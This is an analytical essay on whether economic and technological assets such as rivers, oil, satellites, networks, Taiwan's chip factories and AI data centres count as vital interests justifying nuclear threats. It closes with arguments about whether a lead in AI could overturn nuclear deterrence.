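Pakistan may be the only nuclear state whose reported thresholds for nuclear use include an economic one. The Italian physicists Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini described the thresholds in *Nuclear Safety, Nuclear Stability and Nuclear Strategy in Pakistan* (2002), after interviewing General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. By their account, Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, destabilised it politically, or subjected it to "economic strangling". Their examples of strangling were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus.

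Pakistan has never published these thresholds as official policy, and the wording comes from the interviewers. The economic threshold fits the country's geography. Nearly all of Pakistan's seaborne trade passes through two neighbouring ports at Karachi, and the Indus and its tributaries water about four-fifths of its farmland. India has a much larger navy and lies upstream on the main rivers. Pakistan probably could not break a long blockade with conventional forces, so it has good reason to make India think a blockade might lead to nuclear war.

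India partly tested the water threat on 23 April 2025, when it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers between India and Pakistan. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir the day before. Pakistan's National Security Committee replied that it would regard any attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's water as an act of war and would respond "across the complete spectrum of national power", which plainly leaves room for nuclear weapons. In early May Pakistan's ambassador to Russia, Muhammad Khalid Jamali, explicitly told Russian television that his country would use its full power, "both conventional and nuclear", if India attacked it or disrupted its water.

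The two countries fought for four days that month over the killings at Pahalgam and India's retaliation, not over water. India kept the treaty suspended after the ceasefire, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. That does not prove the threat was a bluff, because India had not stopped the rivers. India has too little storage on them to hold back most of the flow, and would need years to build more dams. For now it can change when the water arrives, which can hurt farmers in the planting season but cannot dry out Pakistan.

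Because dams take so long to build, Pakistan also has conventional military options. In August 2025 the army chief, Asim Munir, reportedly told an audience in Florida that Pakistan would wait for India to build a dam and then destroy it with missiles. Attacking a dam would be dangerous, but unlike a nuclear strike on an Indian city, it could restore the flow of water.

The Indus has the best claim to be vital of all the economic assets in nuclear threats. Pakistan cannot replace the river, and tens of millions of people depend on it for food. The water is a derived interest because it matters for a direct interest, the survival of Pakistan's people, rather than for its economic value.

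### The burning of Kuwait's oil wells

In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait's oil, and Saddam ignored the threat within weeks. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August, and an American-led coalition was preparing to drive it out. In a letter dated 5 January, Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons, or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields and installations. He also warned against terrorist attacks on the coalition. If Saddam ordered such acts, Bush wrote, the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" and Iraq would pay "a terrible price".

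Bush did not mention nuclear weapons in the letter, but many readers took its phrases as a hint at them. James Baker, his secretary of state, presented the letter in Geneva on 9 January to Iraq's foreign minister, who read it and refused to deliver it. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might answer chemical attacks with nuclear weapons, though Bush had already decided against doing so.

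Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells anyway, most of them in late February as they retreated. Everly and Crumpley put the number at 750, while other counts are somewhat lower. The coalition continued its conventional offensive and stopped after freeing Kuwait. In a secret directive of 15 January, Bush had decided that if Iraq destroyed the oil fields, replacing its leadership would become an explicit American objective. This was the main non-nuclear threat he had prepared, but he did not carry out even that, and Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years.

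Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells but did not use chemical weapons, although Bush had threatened the same response to both acts. Supporters of calculated ambiguity sometimes cite the lack of chemical attacks as a success, but they also have to explain why the same threat did not prevent the fires. Saddam may have thought that Americans would see mass killing as a reason to use nuclear weapons and burning oil as much less serious. He may also have held back chemical weapons for reasons unrelated to Bush's letter, such as fear of an Israeli response or an advance on Baghdad.

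Once the wells were burning, a nuclear strike could not have saved them. Firefighters put out the last fire in November 1991, and Kuwait's oil production was back near its pre-war level by 1993. A United Nations commission later ordered Iraq to pay the Kuwaiti national oil company about $14.7 billion for the damage. Iraq finished paying its war compensation in 2022.

The oil had mattered more when Iraq held it. Bush told Pentagon employees in August 1990 that American jobs and freedom would suffer if Saddam controlled the world's great oil reserves, and he sent half a million troops to the Gulf. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not defend it, so Bush could fight with almost no risk of nuclear war. The war shows that the United States would fight for a region's oil and a small state's independence, but not that either was vital in the strict sense.

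### Refineries and the Strait of Hormuz

Ukraine has attacked Russia's oil industry even though Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian drones began hitting refineries regularly in early 2024. Reuters calculated in August 2025 that recent strikes had shut down about 17% of Russia's refining capacity, or 1.1 million barrels a day. Several regions ran short of petrol, and the government restricted exports. Oil and gas brought in roughly 30% of federal revenue in 2024, much of which paid for the war.

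Russia responded to Ukraine's strikes on its refineries with air defences, repairs and heavy attacks on Ukraine's energy system. In March 2025 Putin agreed with President Trump to a 30-day pause in strikes on energy facilities, though Russia and Ukraine soon accused each other of breaking it. Putin made no nuclear threat credible enough to stop the strikes, and a nuclear response would have been far out of proportion to the damage. Refineries had spare capacity, engineers could repair many of them within weeks, and Russia could still export crude oil.

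Russia's 2024 nuclear principles give no special protection to refineries or the wider oil industry, which funds much of the state. They do cover an economic target when it is connected to territory. They list attempts to isolate part of Russia's territory, including by blocking vital transport links, among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter. Planners were probably thinking of Kaliningrad, the Russian region cut off from the rest of the country by Lithuania and Poland.

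The 2026 war in the Gulf did far more economic damage. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Tehran warned tankers away from the Strait of Hormuz and fired at a few. According to NDTV's *Iran Found Its 'Nuclear Weapon'. Now The US Has To Adapt* (2026), the response of insurers and shipowners then caused traffic to collapse within hours. The price of crude oil passed $110 a barrel. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The Media Line's *Trump Threatens New Strikes on Iran if Hormuz Stays Shut*.

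This was the kind of loss that American governments had feared since the 1940s, and the 2025 National Security Strategy still counted an open strait among the country's core interests. In April, Trump threatened to destroy Iranian power plants and bridges, which are targets for conventional bombs, and told Iran's leaders they would be "living in Hell" unless they reopened the strait. The United States also imposed a naval blockade and began clearing mines. The fighting over the strait continued, and in August another attack hit a ship there, hours after Washington had announced new economic measures against Iran (Altman, 2026, *Ship Struck In Strait Of Hormuz Hours After Trump's "Economic D-Day" Campaign*).

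Commentary about the strait mostly used nuclear language as a metaphor. NDTV's headline meant that Iran could deter its enemies by threatening the world economy, as a nuclear state deters its enemies by threatening their cities. The comparison explains Iran's bargaining power, but Iran closed the strait after its enemies had attacked, so the threat had not prevented the war. The closure was also reversible, unlike a nuclear strike, because Iran could let ships through again.

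The Carter Doctrine did not strictly apply, because it concerned outside forces and Iran is part of the region. The case is a fairly good test of how far Washington would go to protect oil when no rival great power was about to take over the Gulf. The United States responded with a large conventional war effort. The case can't show whether it would have run a serious nuclear risk, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. An American nuclear strike would not have solved the problem either, because insurers and crews would hardly have returned to a strait where a nuclear weapon had just exploded.

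China and India, both nuclear-armed, were among the four largest buyers of oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, along with Japan and South Korea. Neither is known to have made a nuclear threat to reopen the strait. Both could look for other suppliers and negotiate with Tehran, and neither faced collapse. NDTV's *The US Was Right* put the possible cost to India at 1% of its output.

### Can a country recover from economic loss?

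In all of these cases, the states that lost oil or income could recover, which is the main reason to doubt that an economic asset can be vital. A country can drill new wells, rebuild refineries, or borrow money and buy oil from someone else, so the harm is temporary and usually small compared with the destruction of its cities.

The financial firm Morningstar estimated that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could cost the world between $330 billion and $2.2 trillion, NDTV reported, with the higher figure for a longer war and worse disruption. That is roughly 0.3% to 2% of the world's annual output of about $115 trillion. Poorer importers suffered more than this average suggests, and countries such as Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had to ration fuel, but no government fell to an invader because of the closure.

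Defenders of an economic threshold reply that a price rise is different from a strangled economy. Henry Kissinger made this distinction after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. In a Business Week interview published in January 1975, he distinguished using force in a dispute over price from using it against "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world." He also said that it would be reckless for a president to take military action in the Middle East without worrying about the Soviet response. So he was prepared to consider risking war with a nuclear power over oil, but only if the loss was grave enough.

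Strangling an economy can threaten the state in two ways. People may die for lack of food, heat or medicine, and the armed forces may lose the fuel and parts they need to resist an attack. Suppose that, on the scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, the income a country would lose in a year without imported fuel counts as 1. If the shortage also created a 10% chance that an enemy would conquer the country, and it valued its independence at 60, that risk would add 6, for a total of 7. Stockpiles and other suppliers might reduce the chance of conquest to 1%, and that alone would lower the total to 1.6.

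Japan in 1941 shows how far a government may go when it thinks it is being cut off from supplies it needs to survive. That summer the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off its oil, about four-fifths of which had come from America. Japan's stocks would have lasted less than two years of war. In December its leaders attacked the United States, a much stronger country, partly so they could seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before their own fuel ran out. They did this even though several of them doubted they could win a long war.

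Japan could have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China. Its leaders were fighting for an empire that needed oil, and many Japanese would have been safer without that empire. Judging a claim that an economy is being strangled therefore requires knowing what the attacker wants in return for stopping. Withdrawing from someone else's country may harm a state's people far less than war would, but disarming or submitting may expose them to worse demands.

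States have also survived economic losses that might seem fatal. International sanctions wrecked Iraq's economy in the 1990s, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an invasion removed him. North Korea lost its Soviet aid and then suffered a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people, but its regime survived. These cases are evidence against the idea that economic collapse reliably destroys a government. They are weaker evidence against a threshold for nuclear use that is meant to protect the population, because North Koreans starved even though their regime survived.

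A slow loss also gives a state time to try other remedies. A blockaded country can ration its stocks, send convoys, attack the blockading ships with conventional weapons or look for a mediator. Each failed attempt makes the country's nuclear threat easier to believe, because it leaves fewer other ways to avoid disaster. Pakistan would run out of these options much sooner than France or the United States, since it has fewer alternative supplies and a stronger neighbour.

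## Satellites, computer networks and chip factories

Pakistan has a strong case for calling the waters of the Indus a vital interest because people would go hungry without them. Hardly anyone would die immediately if a country lost a satellite or a chip factory, and governments value these assets mostly for what they support, such as an army's communications or a country's industry. American governments have still called access to space and leadership in AI vital. They have also threatened to respond to attacks on satellites, and a 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to attacks on infrastructure.

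### Access to space

The firmest statement about space is in the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017), published in December of President Trump's first year in office. It calls "unfettered access to and freedom to operate in space" a vital interest. The United States would meet any attack on critical parts of its space system, or harmful interference with them, that directly affected this interest with "a deliberate response at a time, place, manner, and domain of our choosing". SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump National Security Strategy Promotes, Protects Space* reprints the passage.

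"Domain" is the military's word for land, sea, air, space or cyberspace, so the United States might answer an attack on a satellite by bombing a base on the ground. The passage neither mentions nuclear weapons nor excludes them. It also lets officials ignore an incident by deciding that it was not harmful enough or that the satellite was not critical. The White House's fact sheet on its 2018 space strategy, *President Donald J Trump Unveiling America First National Space Strategy*, repeated both the claim and the threat. A later Department of Defense briefing on military space strategy also referred to the country's "vital interests in space".

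Earlier documents used the word more modestly. The *National Security Space Strategy*, published in 2011 by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, says that space systems are "vital to monitoring strategic and military developments". Here "vital" means necessary for a particular job. The reasons given in the fact sheet for access to space are security, prosperity and scientific knowledge, all of which lie outside space, although the 2017 wording makes access sound like an end in itself.

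How much a satellite matters therefore depends on what it does. Satellites that warn of nuclear attack have the strongest claim to be vital interests, because retaliation may depend on them. The case for the Global Positioning System (GPS) is mixed. A 2019 study for the US government estimated that losing it would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day, less than 2% of the country's daily output. Some people might die because ambulances arrived late, but the country would survive. GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so an attack on them could alarm the US government for a reason unrelated to navigation.

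No country has destroyed an American satellite, so nobody has tested the threat directly. The nearest case is a cyberattack in February 2022. As Russia invaded Ukraine, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. The United States publicly blamed Russia in May and announced no military response. The satellite was unharmed, and the United States could reasonably have decided that a commercial internet service for Europeans was not a critical part of its own space system.

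That October a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine might become legitimate targets. The White House promised to respond to any attack on American infrastructure, without saying how. Russia kept jamming satellite signals but shot no satellites down. The American warning may have helped deter Russia, but Russia also had little to gain from shooting them down. Starlink, the network Ukraine's army relied on most, already had thousands of satellites, so destroying a few would hardly have affected it.

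### A nuclear threat against cyberattack

Computer networks are harder to protect with threats, because an attacker can reach them from another continent and may be able to hide his identity. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (January 2013) nevertheless proposed keeping nuclear weapons as part of the deterrent. A panel of outside experts wrote the report for the US Secretary of Defense, and it carries a warning that it may not represent official policy.

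The panel studied military networks for 18 months. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Flimsy cybersecurity for US military is 'magnet to US opponents'*, it concluded that American forces could not be confident their systems would work during an attack by a capable enemy. The panel also likened the possible consequences, in some ways, to those of the nuclear threat during the Cold War. The advice that drew most attention, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Pentagon cyberdefenses weak, report warns*, was to keep the threat of a nuclear strike as a deterrent to a major cyberattack.

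The panel used "major attack" to mean one much worse than any that had happened. It used the term "existential cyber attack" for one that damaged power, fuel, communications and other essential services so badly that the government might lose control of the country. Only a few states could attempt this. Such an attack would threaten two direct interests, the people and their government, and the computers would matter because both depended on them.

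The report also argued, less controversially, that nuclear weapons themselves need protection from hackers. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013) called the panel's recommendations sensible and said that forces able to survive a first strike by hackers would deter more effectively. Federal News Network reported that James Miller, who helped lead a later study for the Board, told the Senate that nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons all had to work after the most advanced cyberattack. That study advised against connecting new nuclear weapons to networks by default. Networks that carry launch orders are vital for the same reason as the weapons, and a state can believe this without being willing to use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that cuts off power.

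In the *Washington Post* that June, Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, and Steven Andreasen, a former White House arms control official, objected to the nuclear threat. They thought the threat would be hard to believe because a cyberattack was unlikely to do nearly as much damage as a nuclear attack. They also worried that it would give other countries a new reason to want nuclear weapons.

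The first objection is strong against ordinary hacking and weaker against the panel's extreme case. Even in that case, a president would have to be sure who was responsible before ordering a nuclear strike, and investigators can take weeks to trace an attack. By then the country might be restoring its power stations, and a nuclear strike would prevent further harm only if the enemy could still cause more.

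### "Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks"

Five years later, part of the panel's idea appeared in official policy. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of itself, its allies and its partners. These circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian populations and infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their warning and command systems.

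The inclusion of civilian infrastructure caused an argument before the Review was published. In January 2018 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked draft under a headline about responding to devastating cyberattacks with nuclear arms. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters it was "fundamentally not true" that the United States wanted new low-yield nuclear weapons to respond to cyberattacks.

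The text supports the newspaper more than Selva's denial might suggest. It defines an attack by its target and seriousness, without specifying the weapon. If hackers killed as many Americans as a bombing campaign would, their attack could qualify. Selva may still have been right about the new weapons, since the Pentagon justified them mainly by Russia's large stock of similar ones. The Review also kept the usual promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none and were obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to change that promise if non-nuclear technologies became more dangerous.

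The Biden administration dropped the phrase and the examples from its 2022 Review but kept the general condition about extreme circumstances and vital interests. It said that nuclear weapons were still needed to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", which could presumably include a severe enough cyberattack. In 2021, Britain had similarly reserved the right to review its own promise to non-nuclear states if emerging technologies came to have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons.

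Attacks on networks have so far fallen well short of these thresholds. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. The United States blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and later charged six Russian officers. In May 2021 a criminal gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast, to shut its pipeline for nearly a week. Drivers queued for petrol, but the government treated the attack mainly as a crime.

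Combs (2026) reported in *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume* that Iran had threatened further disruption soon after cyberattacks on American water systems. Poisoning a city's water would be far more serious than interrupting a petrol supply, and a government might well call it a strategic attack, but breaking into a water company's computers is much less serious than poisoning the water.

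An alliance commitment can give states a reason to defend a network beyond the value of the network itself. NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its promise of mutual defence, and extended this to attacks in space in 2021. After Iranian hackers shut down many Albanian government services in 2022, Albania's prime minister considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5, but decided against it and broke off relations with Iran instead.

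### Do chips make Taiwan vital?

Taiwan's factories have made most of the world's most advanced computer chips for several years. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them for foreign designers, including Nvidia, whose processors run most advanced AI. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and an American industry association estimated that replacing Taiwan's factories for made-to-order chips would take at least three years and cost $350 billion.

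Some people think this dependence protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison called it a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in 2021. The dependence might deter China from a war that would cut off its own supply of chips, or it might lead the United States to defend Taiwan because it could not do without the factories.

American policy has weakened the first effect. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, including those TSMC makes, so China would lose less if a war cut off its supply from Taiwan. But China still uses large numbers of simpler Taiwanese chips. The second effect depends on how quickly other countries build their own factories. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in the United States, mostly in Arizona, and American leaders will have less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips once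 TSMC's American plants can replace more of them.

The United States was willing to run risks for Taiwan long before TSMC opened in 1987. It drew up nuclear plans during the 1958 crisis over Quemoy. In 1996, when TSMC was still a modest company behind the leading American manufacturers, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island after China fired missiles into nearby waters. These cases show that Washington had reasons other than chips to run those risks, though the chips may also be important now.

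The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says that Taiwan receives attention "partly" because of its dominance in semiconductors, but "mostly" because of its location, which gives access to the chain of islands farther out in the Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. The strategy calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority", but it does not promise to fight for the island or threaten nuclear use.

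On that account, chips add to the stake without creating it, and how much they add depends on whether the factories would survive a war. Suppose that, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, losing Taiwan would be a loss of 8 to the United States for reasons of geography and alliances, and a further 2 because of the chips. A threat that prevented an invasion would avoid the full loss of 10. But if a war had a 75% chance of wrecking the factories even when the United States won, fighting could save only a quarter of the chips' value on average, or 0.5, and the stake would fall to 8.5. If China captured the factories intact and kept selling to American customers, giving in might preserve more of the supply than fighting would.

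Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a policy based on the factories' fragility in "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal. They doubted that the United States could keep deterring China by threatening a major war, so they proposed that Taiwan instead threaten to destroy its own chip factories, most importantly TSMC's, if China invaded. To make the threat credible, Taiwan might set up an automatic system to carry it out once an invasion was certain. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole when the nest is overturned.

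Like the plans to wreck Saudi refineries, this is a policy of denial, and both are weak if the invader mainly wants something else. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island made chips, and it lists national reunification among its core interests. Chinese leaders willing to fight the United States for the island might also accept losing some factories. Demolishing them would also hurt everyone else, starting with the Taiwanese, whose exports depend heavily on chips.

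Taiwanese officials disliked the idea of blowing up the chip factories. In 2022 Chen Ming-tong, head of the island's intelligence service, said this was unnecessary because the factories could not work without foreign equipment and materials. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had made much the same point that summer. If they were right, an invasion would shut down production without any explosives, and China would already know that it could not seize a working industry. In 2023 the defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

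### AI among the "core, vital national interests"

The 2025 strategy gives AI a more prominent place than chips. It lists five things the United States wants "in and from the world", the last of which is to ensure that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", "drive the world forward". The next paragraph calls all five "core, vital national interests" and says that the country neglects them at its peril.

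The other four aims suggest that the White House was using the words loosely. The first is a Western Hemisphere stable enough to discourage mass migration to the United States, and the second includes open sea lanes and reliable supply chains. The other two concern Europe's freedom and self-confidence, and keeping an adversary from dominating the Middle East and its oil. The list leaves out the country's own survival, because the strategy covers that in an earlier passage about what Americans want "first and foremost", so it is evidently a list of foreign policy priorities.

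The AI item is about whose products and technical rules the rest of the world adopts, which is also not something an enemy could attack in a single blow. The United States would fail to achieve this if most countries chose Chinese AI models, but a nuclear threat would be poorly suited to winning them back. The item doesn't mention data centres or a lead over China in computing power. A sentence elsewhere lists AI among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power", but the proposed response is to invest in research.

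The strategy assigns nuclear weapons a different task, calling for a strong nuclear deterrent and new missile defences "to protect the American people, American assets overseas, and American allies". "Assets" could mean military bases or the property of American companies, such as a data centre that Amazon owns in the Gulf. But the sentence covers missile defences as well as nuclear weapons, and a government may want to shoot down drones heading for a company's building without wanting to use nuclear weapons to protect it.

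The nuclear reviews of 2018 and 2022 say that the United States might use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances to defend its vital interests, and the 2025 strategy says that technological leadership is one. Concluding from these documents that the United States might use nuclear weapons to stay ahead in AI would mean assuming that officials in different governments meant the same thing by "vital" and ignoring the condition about extreme circumstances. The same reasoning would also suggest that the United States might use nuclear weapons to prevent mass migration.

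Analysts also disagree about how far the strategy guides policy. In *Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026), James Acton notes that one official, Michael Anton, reportedly wrote most of the strategy and then left the government. Acton thinks the document is as likely to be forgotten as to become the basis of later policy. His colleague Ariel Levite sees it as proof that the president's actions follow from a settled view of the world. Even on Levite's reading, the strategy commits the United States to pursuing its own interests narrowly, not to accepting a nuclear risk for AI.

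### The August 2026 technology strategy

Nine months later, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) explained how research should support the earlier document. It calls leadership in science and technology a national security "objective". It also says the country should make it very unlikely that rivals' scientific advances will upset the American "ability to protect its vital interests". This wording treats technology as a means of protecting vital interests, and it would make little sense if technology were simply one of them.

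The strategy goes further than its predecessor in saying that approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It places AI alongside biotechnology and quantum technology as fields whose consequences for security are still uncertain. This is a more serious view of AI than the hope of setting the world's standards, but the government does not say what it would do if a rival achieved artificial general intelligence first. Its remedy is to lead the research so that a breakthrough doesn't surprise the country.

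It threatens no particular response to an attack on chips or data centres either. The main approach is "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. The White House takes the nuclear forces as its model, because an enemy would have to deal with submarines, land-based missiles and bombers at the same time, and no single invention would defeat all three. It wants similar redundancy elsewhere, including rockets ready to replace lost satellites at short notice.

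If this works, the assets should become less vital in the strict sense. A country that can replace a satellite within days loses only a few days of service when an enemy destroys one, so it has much less reason to risk a nuclear war over the loss. Heavy spending on protecting a technology may therefore make a government less likely to need to threaten anyone over it.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

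Iran attacked American-owned data centres on 1 March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by landing near it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry research body, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

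Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. Its region in the Emirates had three zones and lost two. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported problems, but AP reported that the disruption stayed fairly local. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the damaged sites were still offline.

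Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, in effect claiming that it was a military target. Amazon would not comment. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified government work stays in separate facilities used only by the United States, though the strikes may have affected some less sensitive data.

At the end of March they threatened to attack 18 American companies in the region, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, if any more Iranian leaders were assassinated. NDTV's *'US Forces Ready'* quotes an unnamed White House official, who replied that the American military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran" and pointed to a 90% fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks. The official treated the threat as a problem for air defence and the wider campaign against Iran, and did not describe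 the companies' buildings as a vital interest or promise a special punishment for hitting them.

On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed more of Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported no immediate comment from Bahrain, Washington or Amazon, and nobody had independently confirmed the claim. The United States had stepped up its attacks on Iran in the preceding days, so its later strikes can't be read as a response to the claimed attack.

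In late November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to strike the data centres that American companies were building in the region if the United States resumed the war. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". He also predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. Experts interviewed by CNN doubted this and thought the Gulf states might suffer more (IBTimes UK, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*, 2026). President Trump had already called a return to war "highly unlikely" (IBTimes UK, *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*), so his restraint in November would not show that Rezaei's threat had worked.

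Rezaei was threatening the data centres to put pressure on Washington. His threat would be more effective if Washington valued them more, so American officials have a reason not to exaggerate the centres' importance in public.

The attacks are a poor test of what the United States would do to protect frontier compute. The sites hit in March ran ordinary business services, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing Iran for other reasons. But the attacks do show that an enemy can disable large American data centres for half a year without provoking a nuclear threat, even though the US government had placed AI among its vital interests a few months earlier.

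### Vital for what they support

None of these assets qualifies as a direct interest. Warning satellites and the networks that carry launch orders have the strongest claim to be derived interests, provided nothing else could replace them.

Power and water networks can also qualify as vital interests, but only if an attack is severe enough to endanger much of the population or the government's control of the country. Access to space is too broad a category to judge as a whole, since it covers both warning satellites and a company's internet service.

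Chip factories have a weaker claim to be vital interests. Washington might risk a nuclear war over Taiwan, but it was prepared to do that before the factories existed, and it puts geography first in its own strategy. The chips would be vital, even as a derived interest, only if losing them would leave the United States unable to defend itself before it could build replacements. An army might manage for three years if it had large stocks of weapons and older chips, but perhaps not if it depended on a constant supply of the newest processors.

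## What would have to be believed about AI

The argument for protecting chip factories is mostly about what armies and industries need now. The argument for protecting frontier compute is about what AI may let a state do later, which nobody can observe yet. A government that accepted a risk of nuclear war for its data centres would be acting on beliefs about the future. It would have to believe four things:

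1. Leading in AI could give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all other states, nuclear-armed ones included.
2. The lead would last long enough for the state to use it.
3. The lead depends on particular buildings and chips that the state could not replace in time.
4. Leaders would recognise all this while they could still affect the outcome.

The argument also depends on there being a rival, because losing its data centres threatens a state only if a competitor then pulls far enough ahead to dominate it. A country without competitors would be poorer than it had hoped to be after such a loss, but it would keep its independence.

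### Premise 1: a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for the first premise. Dan Hendrycks directs a research organisation concerned with AI risk, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks, to speed up every kind of military research at once. This could give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to cripple others with cyberattacks or drones but not to stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Or it could give a state a "strategic monopoly", the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation as well, which would leave its rivals at its mercy.

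Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage. To get one, a state would need to counter the weapons a rival has left after a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sensors that reveal missile submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and missile defences that stop the remaining missiles. They also allow for weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leader in AI could "obliterate the military power of a rival without taking significant casualties". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which quotes him, calls this view the dominance doctrine. It contrasts this with the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one country defeat all the others.

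James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AI could end nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. He doubts that it will do either, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at the same time and nobody could rehearse them.

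A hypothetical example shows why the lack of a rehearsal matters. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy them all only about 13% of the time, and on average two would survive. If the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, the attacker would destroy them all about 82% of the time. A leader considering the attack would need to know whether the chance was 99% or 99.9%, and a simulation could not establish that.

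Fearon also thinks a threatened state could respond, even if it had no advanced AI of its own. The table lists his main countermeasures.

| What AI might let an attacker do | What the defender could do |
|---|---|
| Break into nuclear command systems | Cut them off from outside networks, which engineers call air-gapping, and protect radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes |
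| Predict the defender's moves | Choose between plans at random, for instance by tossing a coin in private |
| Find submarines, bombers and mobile launchers | Add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits |
| Shoot down missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by undersea drone or by smuggling |
| Take control of missiles in flight | Program them before launch so that they need no further contact |

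A few of these have precedents. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Moscow developed partly out of concern about American missile defence. He also cites Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bombers, for which it smuggled drones deep into Russia. A colleague suggested to him that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

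Fearon's argument also applies to economic strength. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI boom that made America many times richer would not change that. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it has more at stake, as the formula for critical risk also implies.

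However, the countermeasures take time, and AI might advance very quickly. A country can toss a coin today, but it may need years to build new submarines or redesign its command system. The raid on the Russian bombers also shows that a nuclear power can leave its weapons exposed to a new kind of attack. Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. If the police found a foreign nuclear device in an American port, the discovery could start the war the device was meant to prevent. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence may bring new risks. He also admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks that is far-fetched.

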